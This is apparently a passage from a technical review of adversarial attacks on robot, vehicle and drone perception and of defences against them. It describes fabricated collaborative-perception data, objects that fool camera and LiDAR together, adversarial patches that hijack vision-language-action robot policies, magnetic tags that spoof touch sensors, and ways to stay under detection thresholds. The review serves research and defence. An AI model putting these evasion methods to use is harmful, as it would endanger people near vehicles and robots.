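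ROBOSAC has to allow some disagreement, because vehicles share data to learn about things they can't see for themselves, so a small falsehood could go undetected. Suppose the vehicle sees ten cars and an attacker adds an eleventh in its blind spot. If the software counts the extra car as one complete mismatch among eleven, the disagreement is about 0.09, far below the 0.3 threshold used in the tests. Li, Fang and colleagues acknowledged that an attack with a subtle effect on the output could get past their defence, but knew of none at the time.

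*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) describes attacks that use fabricated data to make a chosen object appear or disappear, which succeeded in more than 86% of simulated cases. As a defence, it proposes that vehicles exchange maps of the free and occupied space they can see, so that an honest vehicle with a clear view can contradict a report of a car that isn't there. This detected 91.5% of the attacks with 3% false alarms, but it requires an honest vehicle that can see the relevant part of the road.

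Physical attacks raise a different problem for ROBOSAC, which treats the vehicle's own perception as the standard. If a patch in front of the vehicle misleads only its own sensor, its honest teammates will seem to be wrong, and the vehicle may reject them. If an altered object misleads every vehicle in the same way, they will all agree on the wrong answer.

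## Agreement between different kinds of sensor

An altered surface can mislead several cameras at once, because they all record the same light. A sensor that measures something other than the surface's appearance may be unaffected. Many self-driving cars carry LiDAR, which times laser pulses to measure the distance to points all around the car. A printed sticker on a stop sign doesn't change the sign's shape, which LiDAR can measure. A robot arm has sensors that measure the angle of each joint, and a sticker doesn't change those angles either.

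This defence assumes that an attacker can't corrupt both sensors in matching ways. It also depends on how the robot uses the second reading. In their survey, Li, Zheng and colleagues list the fragility of sensor fusion among the overlooked problems in robot safety.

### Merging readings and comparing them

Sensor fusion merges the readings from several sensors into one estimate. A consistency check keeps the readings separate, compares them, and raises an alarm if they disagree.

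Suppose the car ahead is 20 metres away. The camera estimates its distance with a typical error $\sigma_C$ of 2 metres, and the LiDAR with a typical error $\sigma_L$ of 0.5 metres. A standard way to fuse the two readings $z_C$ and $z_L$ is to give more weight to the more accurate one:

$$\hat z = \frac{z_C/\sigma_C^2 + z_L/\sigma_L^2}{1/\sigma_C^2 + 1/\sigma_L^2} .$$

The LiDAR gets 94% of the weight. If an attack changes the camera's reading from 20 to 30 metres, the merged estimate is 20.6 metres. If it changes the LiDAR's reading by the same amount instead, the merged estimate is 29.4 metres, because the correct camera reading gets only 6% of the weight.

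In a neural network, the weight given to each sensor can change with the input, so an attack might also increase the influence of the sensor it corrupts. If a patch changed the camera's reading to 30 metres and made its typical error appear to be 0.25 metres, the merged estimate would be 28 metres, even though the LiDAR was working perfectly.

A consistency check measures the gap between the same two readings. Ordinary errors produce a typical gap of about 2 metres, so an alarm threshold of 6 metres causes few false alarms. A false reading of 30 metres from either sensor opens a gap of about 10 metres and sets off the alarm. But the gap is the same whichever sensor is wrong, so the car needs other information, such as a radar reading, to decide which one to believe. It could instead act on the shorter distance, but an attacker could then stop it by faking an obstacle.

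The attacker can also try to stay below the threshold. Adding 5 metres to the LiDAR's reading moves the merged estimate by 4.7 metres and sets off the alarm in only about three frames out of ten. If the errors vary from frame to frame, a check that counts alarms over several frames would probably detect the attack.

### One object that misleads both sensors

Early attacks on self-driving cars usually targeted one sensor. Stickers changed an object's colours but hardly affected LiDAR. Lasers could add false points to a LiDAR scan, but nobody had shown that they could fool the camera's detector. Many researchers regarded sensor fusion as a general defence, reasoning that a good enough fusion program could always rely on the sensor the attacker had not reached.

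*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) looks for a single object that would defeat both sensors. The method changes the object's shape because a dent in a traffic cone alters both where the laser pulses land and how the cone looks in the camera image. It starts with a 3D model of an ordinary cone and moves the corner points of its surface. After each change, it computes the new camera image and LiDAR points, then uses gradients from both to make the next change.

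The LiDAR software sorts points into small cells and calculates features such as the average height of the points in each cell. The sorting step had no useful gradient because a point is either inside a cell or outside it. Cao and colleagues replaced this hard boundary with a smooth approximation, much as BPDA does. They also assumed full knowledge of the fusion program.

Three types of altered object, each tested in 100 recorded driving scenes, escaped detection more than 91% of the time by the fusion programs in Apollo and Autoware.AI, two open-source driving systems. An object optimised to evade one fusion program also evaded another about 75% of the time. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit an altered traffic cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

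The physical evidence is more limited. A real LiDAR mounted on a vehicle failed to detect a 3D-printed object in 107 of 108 frames. The test with both sensors used a miniature scene, in which both missed the object at 85% to 90% of 20 randomly chosen positions. This shows that a physical object can mislead camera and LiDAR together, but it doesn't measure how often a full-size car would crash.

Cao and colleagues evaluated defences such as transforming the inputs to the neural networks and training the networks on additional data. They also considered a separate emergency brake that uses radar or ultrasound, but they argue that it would not remove the danger, citing a study in which such brakes failed to prevent a crash 60% of the time. Even a successful emergency stop can cause a rear-end collision.

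### When the camera is the weaker sensor

An attacker may not have to optimise against both sensors. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) designed an object that hides a car when placed on its roof. They optimised its shape and colours over all the vehicles in a dataset, so the same object could go on any car. They attacked MMF, a detector that extracts features from the camera image and the LiDAR points separately, then projects the image features into 3D space to combine them with the LiDAR features.

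To find out which sensor was responsible, they ran the optimisation with gradients from the camera, the LiDAR or both. The object always appeared in both sensors' simulated data. The table shows the share of previously detected cars that the detector then missed, on the public KITTI dataset and on XENITH, a larger collection recorded in North American cities.

| Detector | Gradients used | KITTI | XENITH |
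|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and LiDAR | None (random object) | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| Camera and LiDAR | LiDAR | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Camera | 26.1% | 42.8% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Both | 32.8% | 43.2% |
| LiDAR alone | LiDAR | 31.9% | 23.8% |

Adding a camera made the detector much harder to fool through the LiDAR, but the camera itself was easier to attack. On the XENITH dataset, the combined detector missed almost twice as many cars under attack as the LiDAR-only detector. On KITTI, the two detectors were about equally vulnerable. A second sensor can therefore improve accuracy on ordinary roads without improving security.

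The rooftop object also made the detector report cars that didn't exist, sometimes far behind the object. The detector combines the sensors by matching each LiDAR point with a pixel. If the match is a few pixels off, a distant point can receive features from the object on the roof. These mismatches arise partly because the camera takes its picture at one instant while the LiDAR scans continuously. If a full scan takes a tenth of a second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second moves two metres during the scan.

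Tu and colleagues tried three defences on XENITH. Without a defence, the object caused a missed or false car in 49.76% of cases. JPEG compression only reduced this to 49.60%, probably because an object optimised for many positions doesn't depend on the fine detail that compression removes. Training the detector on the attack reduced it to 14.97%, and adding filters that smooth the camera features reduced it to 10.82%. Precision on clean data fell only from 84.64% to 83.97%.

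The best defence cut missed cars from 43.15% to 3.57%, but false detections only from 11.77% to 7.53%. Tu and colleagues think false detections persist because they come partly from mismatches between points and pixels, which training doesn't correct.

*What Would Trojans Do?* (2023), by contrast, reports that camera-only attacks had limited effect on vehicles with several sensors, and identifies LiDAR as the sensor that most needs protection. The way the systems combine their sensors may explain the disagreement. In MMF, corrupted camera features can influence the detection itself, while a system that detects objects separately with each sensor can still use the LiDAR's result. The paper proposes a monitor that estimates how likely a disagreement between sensors is, and a fusion method that merges each sensor's separate tracks of moving objects.

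### False LiDAR points that match the camera

An attacker who corrupts only the LiDAR can pass a consistency check by choosing false points that fit the camera image. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) assumes an attacker with a laser that can add up to 200 false points to a scan. The attacker doesn't touch the camera and knows nothing about the perception software.

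The first attacks added false LiDAR points without regard to the camera. Fusing the camera and LiDAR data filtered out most of these attacks, because the camera showed an empty road where the LiDAR points suggested a car. Against some programs, the success rate was below 1%.

Their second attack put the points directly in front of or behind a real car. A detector draws a box around the car in the camera image, but the box doesn't show how far away the car is. Every point that would appear inside the box lies within a pyramid-shaped region, called a frustum, that extends outward from the camera. False points anywhere in the frustum are consistent with the camera image, which shows a car in that direction.

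A check could estimate the car's distance from its apparent size, but only imprecisely. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car that appears 90 pixels wide could be 1.6 metres wide and 17.8 metres away, 1.8 metres wide and 20 metres away, or 2 metres wide and 22.2 metres away. Unless the car's true width is known, the check would have to accept any distance in this range.

Hallyburton and colleagues tested three detectors that used only LiDAR and five that combined it with a camera, in more than 75 million simulated attacks. All eight were significantly vulnerable. The false LiDAR points did not have to trace the outline of a car. A random cluster worked about as well, which makes the attack easier to carry out with an imprecise laser. The attack could also make a real car seem to disappear or move. Some fusion programs accept only one 3D object for each box in the camera image, so if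 they accept the false car, they drop the real one.

The attack also got past defences designed for false LiDAR points, including CARLO, which rejects an object if many laser pulses seem to have passed through it, and ShadowCatcher, which checks for the gap in the scan that a solid object should leave behind it. Hallyburton and colleagues also kept the false points consistent from frame to frame, which misled the car's object tracking and caused dangerous driving in simulations with Apollo.

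### Attacks on camera and LiDAR in 2026

The attacks by Cao's and Tu's groups used gradients from the detectors, but *Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) needs only the detectors' final boxes and confidence scores. A language model edits two text descriptions of a pedestrian, one for shape and one for appearance, for example by adding a bag in the pedestrian's hand or changing the clothing. An image generator and a 3D program turn the descriptions into an object, which the attacker inserts into recorded camera images and LiDAR scans. The language model then uses the detectors' scores to choose the next edit.

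They optimised each object against the camera detector YOLOv10x and against MambaFusion, which combines camera and LiDAR data, using up to 800 detector calls per object. They placed the objects 5 to 15 metres ahead of the car in 50 frames and turned each one to four angles. The table shows how often the detectors missed the objects.

| Object optimised against | Camera detector | Fusion detector | Both |
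|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.0% | 20.0% | 1.0% |
| Camera detector only | 78.0% | 23.0% | 20.3% |
| Fusion detector only | 15.0% | 87.0% | 13.7% |
| Both detectors | 68.0% | 96.0% | 64.0% |

These figures also suggest how well a check between the two detectors would work. When the attacker targeted only the fusion detector, the camera detector still found the object in about 84% of the cases that the fusion detector missed, but this fell to a third when the attacker targeted both.

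The objects also worked against detectors not used to optimise them. With BEVFusion in place of MambaFusion, both detectors missed the object 66.2% of the time. On KITTI, which has different cameras and LiDAR, the figure was 58.9%.

All these tests inserted the objects digitally, so nobody has shown that a manufactured version would work. Li, Du and colleagues also tested no defences. Their comparison with earlier attacks contains an error. For Cao and colleagues' object, it lists a miss rate of 18.6% for the camera detector and 20.9% for both detectors together, but the two detectors can't both miss an object more often than the camera detector misses it.

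Attackers can also tamper with the sensors themselves. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes the Perspective-Shift attack, which researchers from Munich presented at VehicleSec in August. The attacker sticks a specific kind of tape over a car's LiDAR or camera. This requires physical access to the car, but both sensors are on the outside, and few drivers check them for tape. If the attacker covers only one sensor, comparing its output with the other's might reveal the problem, though inspecting the sensors before driving would be simpler.

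### Comparing the image with the arm's joints

A robot arm usually has no LiDAR but has proprioception, which Wang, Xu and Li use to check whether a VLA still locates the arm correctly.

They chose the arm because many patches that work across different tasks disturb how the model perceives it. Some, such as UADA patches, produce features that resemble a second arm. VLA-Hijack, another attack from 2026, suppresses the features of the real arm. Neither attack changes the joint angles that the sensors measure.

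The check works as follows:

1. It takes a 3D model of the wrist and gripper, and uses the joint readings to calculate where these parts are. From the camera's known position and lens settings, it then works out which tiles of the image should contain them.
2. It compares the features of every tile with those of typical arm tiles and typical background tiles, which Wang, Xu and Li collected from clean images. For a tile with features $z$, the distance from the typical arm features is

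$$D_R(z) = (z-\mu_R)^{\top}\Sigma_R^{-1}(z-\mu_R) ,$$

where $\mu_R$ is the average of the arm features and $\Sigma_R$ describes how they normally vary. A difference counts for less if arm features often vary in that way. The check calculates the distance from the background, $D_B$, in the same manner. The larger $D_B - D_R$ is, the more the tile resembles the arm.

3. It converts these scores into weights $\pi_k$ that add up to 1, with the highest weights on the tiles that most resemble the arm. The final score is

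$$D_{PV} = \sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k\, d_k^2} ,$$

where $d_k$ is the distance from tile $k$ to the nearest tile that should contain the arm.

If all the weight lies where the arm should be, the score is zero. If a patch eight tiles away receives a quarter of the weight, the score is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 64} = 4$ tiles. If it receives only 2%, the score is about 1.1 tiles.

When the score exceeds a threshold, the defence looks for the part of the image responsible. It calculates how much each pixel affects the score, averages the result over 16 noisy copies of the image, and ignores the region where the arm should be. It then stops the visual encoder from using the most suspicious tiles, one at a time, until the score falls below the threshold or the defence reaches a limit. The defence needs no attacked images for training and doesn't change the VLA's weights.

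### Detection and recovery

Wang, Xu and Li tested the detector on 280 clean and 280 attacked frames from each LIBERO suite. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked frame gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Averaged over the suites, the detector's AUROC ranged from 0.974 to 0.999 on OpenVLA, depending on the attack, and from 0.950 to 0.998 on π0.

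Detectors that used only the image did nearly as well as the joint check against some patches, and one of them, Deep kNN, which detects unusual features, did slightly better on π0 patches. The advantage of the joint readings was clearest when the researchers inserted a picture of a second robot arm. Such a picture looks natural, but the joint readings show that no arm is there. On OpenVLA, the joint check scored 0.974 against this attack, compared with 0.781 for Deep kNN and 0.501 for Jedi, which detects disorder in the image.

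A running robot needs a fixed alarm threshold. The researchers set it by adding patches of random noise to clean images and allowing false alarms on fewer than 5% of these noisy images. With this threshold, the detector found 97.8% of attacked frames on OpenVLA, with false alarms on 1.7% of clean frames, and 93.8% of attacked frames on π0, with false alarms on 0.9% of clean frames.

The next table shows success rates in complete rollouts, averaged over the four suites and rounded to whole percentages. Each condition had 100 rollouts per suite.

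| Condition | OpenVLA, undefended | OpenVLA, defended | π0, undefended | π0, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 68% | 68% | 92% | 92% |
| UADA | 0% | 64% | – | – |
| EDPA | 0% | 62% | 82% | 92% |
| UPA-RFAS | 0% | 63% | 76% | 92% |
| VLA-Hijack | 2% | 62% | 21% | 89% |
| Picture of a second arm | 4% | 60% | 45% | 83% |

The defence restored most of the lost performance and barely reduced performance on clean images. Recovery was less complete when the picture of a second arm was present, particularly on the Long suite, where defended OpenVLA succeeded in 40% of rollouts, compared with 53% without an attack.

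In the real-arm trials, OpenVLA had to put a yellow duck into a blue bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts without a patch, 5 of 20 with a patch and no defence, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence. The detector found the patch in all 20 defended attempts. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from one task and one kind of patch.

The check depends on accurate camera calibration. Rotating the camera's viewpoint by 5 degrees without updating the calibration produced images that the detector distinguished from normal ones with an AUROC of about 0.95. The check can therefore help detect a knocked camera, but an alarm doesn't prove there is an attack. Changes in lighting and background caused less trouble, and the detector's AUROC stayed above 0.9 in every suite.

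### What the two adaptive tests leave open

Wang, Xu and Li adapted UADA in two ways. In one test, they penalised the patch for changing the features of the real arm:

$$L = L_{\text{UADA}} + \lambda\, \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{k \in M} \frac{\lVert z'_k - z_k\rVert_2^2}{\lVert z_k\rVert_2^2} ,$$

where $M$ contains the tiles that show the arm, and $z_k$ and $z'_k$ are their features without and with the patch. The optimisation minimises $L$, averaged over many images. As they increased $\lambda$, the arm's features stayed closer to normal, but the patch became no more harmful than random noise. The same trade-off appeared in the other test, described earlier, in which they penalised the detection score $D_{PV}$.

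The first test supports the idea that these patches do harm by disrupting the model's perception of the arm. The second test is more relevant to evading the detector, because the penalty in the first covers only the tiles where the arm really is. A patch could leave the features of those tiles unchanged and still create a second arm elsewhere, which would trigger the detector.

Both tests used one model and one suite, and both started from UADA. Disturbing the model's perception of the arm may be the easiest way to cause the large errors that UADA aims for. An attacker who only wants the gripper to close beside the cup could try to change where the model perceives the cup. If the arm's features stayed intact, the detector would miss the attack.

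Wang, Xu and Li consider such attacks a smaller threat because the attacker needs to know the task and the object, so the attack may not transfer well. This is reasonable for a patch meant to disrupt any robot in any kitchen, but less reassuring if the attacker can alter the object itself and so already knows what the robot will pick up. Chen and colleagues also found that altered textures can transfer between models, but nobody has reported testing the joint check against such textures.

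A patch on the gripper may also evade the check. Tiles where the arm should be have a distance $d_k$ of zero, so arm-like features there can't raise the score, and the defence excludes this region when it searches for the patch. The test of different patch positions only included patches at least one tile away from the arm. Tae and Lee's gripper patch shows that an attack can succeed from inside the excluded region, at least in a wrist camera's image, but they did not test it against this defence.

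### Which sensors deserve trust

The joint check relies on proprioception because a printed patch can't change it, but a different attack might corrupt the sensor that a defence depends on. Touch sensors, for example, could be used to check a camera because they can detect whether a robot is really holding an object. But Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *PhantomTac* that a thin magnetic tag on the object can falsify what some touch sensors measure.

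A magnetic touch sensor has a soft layer with a magnet inside and several magnetic field sensors underneath. Pressing on the layer moves the magnet, and the sensor converts the change in the field into a force. It subtracts neighbouring field sensors' readings from each other to remove interference from nearby electronics, because a distant source affects them almost equally.

Subtracting one magnetic field sensor's reading from another's cancels interference only if the interfering field is nearly equal at both. A magnet close to the sensors breaks this assumption, because its field falls roughly with the cube of the distance. If the sensors are 2 millimetres apart, a magnet 100 millimetres from the nearer one produces a field only about 6% stronger there than at the other. At 3 millimetres, the field is more than four and a half times as strong at the nearer sensor, so subtraction leaves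 a large false signal.

Zhang and colleagues hid magnets 0.5 millimetres thick under ordinary stickers. To work out where to place the magnets to produce a chosen false force, they bought a touch sensor of the same model as the target and measured its response to a magnet at hundreds of positions. One magnet 3 millimetres wide could add about 4.2 newtons to the measured pressing force, and turning it over reversed the direction of the false force. The attacker doesn't need access to the robot or its software.

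The tags were tested on an arm that closes its gripper on a small paper box until the measured force reaches 1.3 to 2 newtons. Without a tag, all 20 grasps succeeded. A tag that added to the measured force made the gripper stop too early, so the arm dropped the box. A tag that subtracted from it made the gripper keep squeezing until it crushed the box. The attack that added to the measured force still succeeded more than 95% of the time when the grasp was up to 8 millimetres off target.

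In another test, a humanoid robot had to stop its arm when the arm touched a vase. With one tag, the robot pulled back before reaching the vase, and with the opposite tag it kept pushing until the vase fell over.

Zhang and colleagues propose, but did not test, a defence that compares the touch sensor's readings with the gripper's motor current, joint forces and movement. A firm grip should slow the fingers and increase the current. If the touch sensor indicates strong pressure while the current stays low, the controller can ignore the touch reading and keep closing the gripper. If the touch sensor indicates no contact while the current rises and the fingers stop, the controller can stop squeezing.

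How well this comparison would work depends on how accurately the robot can estimate its grip force from the motor signals. Suppose the estimate is accurate only to within 1 newton, and the gripper is supposed to hold the box with 1.5 newtons. A tag that adds 0.9 newtons to the touch reading would pass the check but leave a real grip of only 0.6 newtons. The comparison is likely to be least useful for light, fragile objects, for which a robot most needs its sense of touch.

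Sensors that measure movement can also be attacked. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which sound waves made accelerometers in drones and wearable devices give false readings. An attack on drones studied by Han and Kim, summarised in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), exploits the difference in speed between two sensors. PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used drone control systems, steady the aircraft with fast readings from a gyroscope, which measures rotation, and correct its estimated position with slower GPS readings. A false gyroscope signal changes the drone's flight immediately, but the problem doesn't show in the position estimate until later GPS readings arrive.

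Han and Kim trained a program that watches the drone from outside and chooses the false signals. It steered drones into a target area with a 10-metre radius more than 85% of the time, and got past the built-in safety measures and an advanced anomaly detector. The attacker must be able to inject false gyroscope readings, which is much harder than putting up a sticker. But checking the camera against the gyroscope would not protect a drone from an attacker who can do this.

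## Adversarial training: learning from attacked examples

Adversarial training changes the robot policy itself, whereas most of the defences so far add something around it, such as a filter on the camera image or a check against another sensor. It pairs attacked inputs with the correct outputs and adjusts the model's weights until the model produces the correct output despite the attack.

Adversarial training adds work only before the robot starts, so the finished policy runs at its normal speed, whereas RECLAIM and CertVLA both slow the robot down. Adversarial training also has a better record than most defences, and was the only kind that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner could not weaken in their 2018 re-evaluation.

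However, adversarial training comes with no guarantee. It helps only if the training attacks resemble the ones the robot meets later, the search for training attacks finds ones close to the worst case, and the resulting loss of performance on ordinary tasks is acceptable.

### One training step

Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the smallest average loss $L$, which measures how far the model's movement is from the one in a recorded demonstration. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside this objective. Madry, Makelov and colleagues made the following form standard in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017):

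$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(\pi_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big] .$$

Here $x$ is a camera image, $y$ is the demonstrated movement, and $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximisation finds the most damaging of those changes, and the outer minimisation finds the weights that perform best against it.

Nobody can find the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it:

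1. Draw a batch of recorded images and their demonstrated movements.
2. Start from a random change $\delta$. Run the policy, compute how the loss depends on each pixel, and move each pixel a small step $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss. If the result breaks the limit, move it back to the nearest allowed change. Repeat this $k$ times:

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{Proj}_\Delta\big(\delta + \eta\,\text{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big) .$$

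3. Hold $\delta$ fixed and update the weights once, so that the loss on the attacked images falls.

The next batch needs a new search, because the weights have changed and the old $\delta$ may no longer do any harm.

Each search step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, which is about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. A training step with $k$ search steps therefore takes about $k+1$ times as much computation as usual. With ten search steps, a one-day fine-tuning run takes about eleven days. In *NutVLM*, a defence for driving models, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call adversarial training impractical for large vision-language models because of this extra computation and the loss of clean performance. They give this as a reason for choosing another approach but don't measure it. Work on VLAs has mostly reduced the computation by updating only part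 of the model.

### From faint changes to patches

The choice of $\Delta$ determines which attacks the model learns to resist. In much of the early research, the attacker could change every pixel slightly. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, found that training against such changes gave very little protection against three well-known physical attacks: eyeglass frames that fool face recognition, stickers on stop signs, and adversarial patches.

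They replaced the faint change with a small rectangle that can contain any colours. The attacker then has to choose a position as well as a pattern, and a gradient doesn't directly show where to put a rectangle. They therefore slid a plain grey rectangle across the image, noted where it raised the loss most, and then optimised the colours inside it at that position. A 50 × 50 rectangle has 30,625 possible positions in a 224 × 224 image, and still 324 if it moves ten pixels at a time. They also offered a shortcut that uses the gradient to pick a few positions where the pixels matter most and tries the grey rectangle only there.

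Classifiers that trained on these rectangles resisted all three physical attacks well. This is encouraging for the first premise, since eyeglass frames aren't rectangles.

### Fine-tuning the visual encoder

Xu and colleagues, who designed the EDPA patch attack, also proposed a way to train OpenVLA against it. They update only the visual encoder and leave the language model alone. The encoder $E$ starts as a copy of the original $E_0$, and training minimises

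$$\alpha\,\lVert E(v)-E_0(v)\rVert_2^2 \;+\; (1-\alpha)\,\lVert E(v_\delta)-E_0(v)\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $v$ is a clean image, $v_\delta$ is the same image with a patch, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The first term keeps the embeddings of clean images where they were, so that the language model can still use them. The second term pulls the embeddings of patched images towards those of the clean ones.

The second term trains the encoder to fill in what the patch hides. The surroundings are a good guide when the patch covers an empty stretch of table, but not when it covers the cup. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that training on examples where the cup is hidden could harm the encoder.

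To save computation, they keep the patch from one batch to the next and improve it by one step each time ($k = 1$). They restart it from random noise every 1,000 training steps, so the encoder trains on varied patches at every stage of optimisation. However, this limits each training patch to about 1,000 steps of optimisation, whereas the attack itself may run for 50,000, so the search may stop well short of the worst case.

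The next table gives OpenVLA's average failure rate in LIBERO before and after this training. It also includes APFT, a second training method described below. The team that designed APFT also designed VASA, a newer patch attack, and measured all the figures in the last row.

| Patch | Encoder fine-tuning, Xu and colleagues | APFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% → 26.8% | 23.2% → 23.3% |
| Random noise | 46.7% → 27.2% | 49.5% → 24.1% |
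| UADA | 97.4% → 78.3% | 97.9% → 25.0% |
| UPA | 97.4% → 61.4% | 98.8% → 24.7% |
| EDPA | 100% → 65.8% | 100% → 25.7% |
| VASA | 100% → 96.6% | 100% → 25.9% |

After Xu and colleagues' training, a patch of random noise did almost no harm, so the encoder had learned to ignore an odd square in the picture. Optimised patches still caused many failures. The model failed in about two-thirds of rollouts with EDPA patches, the kind it had trained on, and in 91.2% of those on the Long suite. It did somewhat better against UPA and worse against UADA.

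VASA wiped out nearly all of the benefit. Like EDPA, it disturbs the embeddings, but it is designed mainly to draw the model's attention to the patch, which Xu and colleagues' training doesn't address. They also describe no test with EDPA patches optimised specifically against the tuned encoder, so their results don't show how well it would resist them. An attack of this kind erased most of the apparent benefit of adversarial training for the infrared model described earlier.

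### Keeping attention on the task

A VLA's attention weights add up to one, so whatever share a patch attracts is lost to the gripper and the cup. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *VLAGuard*, try to train this weakness away. Their method, attention-protective fine-tuning (APFT), uses two copies of OpenVLA. The teacher never changes and receives clean images. The student receives the same images with a VASA patch, which the researchers optimise with random rotations, shifts and changes of size. Training updates only the student's visual encoder and combines four terms:

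- The student's embedding of each image tile should point in the same direction as the teacher's.
- When the student produces a movement, it should spread its attention over the image as the teacher does. This term has the largest weight.
- In the parts of the image that matter for the instruction, the embeddings of different tiles should be related to each other as they are in the teacher.
- Over four successive frames, the student's attention should shift from one part of the scene to another in the same way as the teacher's.

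The second term uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$D_{JS}(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M_i = \tfrac12(P_i+Q_i) .$$

The divergence is 0 if the teacher's and student's attention are identical and about 0.69 if they don't overlap at all. Suppose the teacher gives 90% of its attention to the cup and gripper and 10% to everything else, while a patch shifts the student's split to 20% and 80%. The divergence is then about 0.28, and training adjusts the encoder to reduce it.

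The results are much better than those of Xu and colleagues. With VASA patches, the average failure rate fell from 100% to 25.9%, only 2.6 points above the trained model's rate without a patch. The Long suite remained the hardest, with failures in 51.4% of rollouts, but undefended OpenVLA fails in 46.2% of Long rollouts even without a patch.

Yin and Zhang also ran 2,000 trials on a real Piper arm, on five tasks including opening a drawer, pouring liquid and stacking cubes. The undefended policy succeeded in 71.6% of trials without a patch and 23.0% with a printed VASA patch. With the patch present, the policy succeeded in 67.4% of trials after APFT and 40.6% after Xu and colleagues' training. Each figure comes from 500 trials, so chance is very unlikely to explain the undefended policy's drop or APFT's advantage over Xu and colleagues' training.

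### One defence in two papers

*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence called SARF, which is APFT without the fourth term. SARF reduced OpenVLA's failure rate from 100% to 28.6% and raised success on a real Piper arm from 23.0% to 65.0%. The paper's first two authors also wrote *VLAGuard*. When they removed the fourth term from APFT, they reported the same average failure rates as for SARF: 23.5% without a patch, 24.6% with random noise and 28.6% with an optimised patch.

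The two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other. Their attacks, VASA and AGSD, differ slightly in design but have identical failure rates and margins of error on OpenVLA-OFT and π0. Both papers also report the same cube-stacking results for the undefended policy and for Xu and colleagues' training.

It is harder to explain why both papers report that removing the attention term raises the failure rate under attack to 87.5%, with a margin of 1.4. Zhang and colleagues give this result for the Spatial suite alone, whereas Yin and Zhang present it alongside averages over all of LIBERO. The two models also differ, since only one still has the term for successive frames. At least one of these entries is probably a mistake. This doesn't undermine the main results, but it weakens the evidence that the attention term is responsible for them.

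### How hard was the adaptive test?

The APFT and SARF teams optimised new patches against their trained models with full access to the gradients, which Xu and colleagues did not do. This test is stronger than those used for most VLA defences, but it still has gaps.

An attacker who optimises a patch against the trained model should do at least as well as one who uses a ready-made patch. Yin and Zhang mention re-optimising only the VASA patches, so the EDPA patches were presumably ready-made. Yet the re-optimised VASA patch caused failure in 12.8% of rollouts on the Object suite and 23.6% on the Goal suite, compared with 13.5% and 23.8% for the EDPA patch. The differences are within the margin of error, but they suggest that re-optimising gave the attacker almost no advantage. Either few stronger patches existed or the search failed to find them, as can happen with gradient masking.

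One way to tell these apart is to give the attacker more freedom, such as a larger patch. As the patch grows, the failure rate should eventually reach 100%. Yin and Zhang varied the patch from 0 to 8% of the image, but only for the undefended policy.

The attacker also kept the VASA objective, which rewards a patch mainly for attracting attention. APFT trains the model to resist this. An attacker could instead run UADA through the trained model and aim directly for large errors in the movement, or choose a pattern that the model should attend to, such as a picture of a red cup when the instruction mentions one. Yin and Zhang name such patches as a possible next step for attackers.

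An altered object would be an even harder test. Tex3D puts the harmful pattern on the object that the robot has to pick up, so a policy that focuses on the object also focuses on the attack. Training on such textures might help, but neither team used them in training or testing.

The evidence on this point is weaker from the real arm than from simulation. Zhang and colleagues used the same printed patch against every policy, and Yin and Zhang don't mention printing new patches for the trained policy. The rise from 23.0% to 67.4% is therefore best read as protection against an attacker who doesn't know about the training. Both teams tested their training only on OpenVLA. Zhang and colleagues point out that for a model like π0, somebody would first have to work out which attention weights control the movement.

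### Worst cases and ordinary noise

Researchers use the term "adversarial training" loosely. In their survey, Li and colleagues list three object detectors under this heading whose test images show fog or haze. Training on such images is useful, but it is a different method. It minimises the average loss over disturbances that somebody draws at random from a collection $P$,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim P}\big[L(\pi_\theta(\omega(x)),\,y)\big] ,$$

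with an average where adversarial training has a maximum. For a handful of weather conditions, the difference may be small. For a patch it is large, because random sampling will practically never produce one of the rare patterns that an attacker finds by following the gradient.

*STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary-noise training in this sense. It collects 28 kinds of disturbance, 12 to the instruction and 16 to the image, and holds some back for testing. Each has a difficulty between 0 and 1, such as the share of the picture that a blank block covers. The first stage of training starts with mild disturbances to the instruction and makes them harder, then does the same with the image. The second stage uses only clean data, to restore the precision lost in the first.

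On OpenVLA, nearly all the benefit was in language. Success rose from 47.14% to 68.14% with familiar disturbances to the instruction, but only from 47.04% to 51.25% with familiar disturbances to the image. With new image disturbances it barely changed, from 68.56% to 68.63%. A patch of random noise in the image became slightly less harmful, but Xie and colleagues did not test optimised patches. On a real arm running OpenVLA-OFT, success with three kinds of image disturbance rose from 29 to 42 out of 60 attempts.

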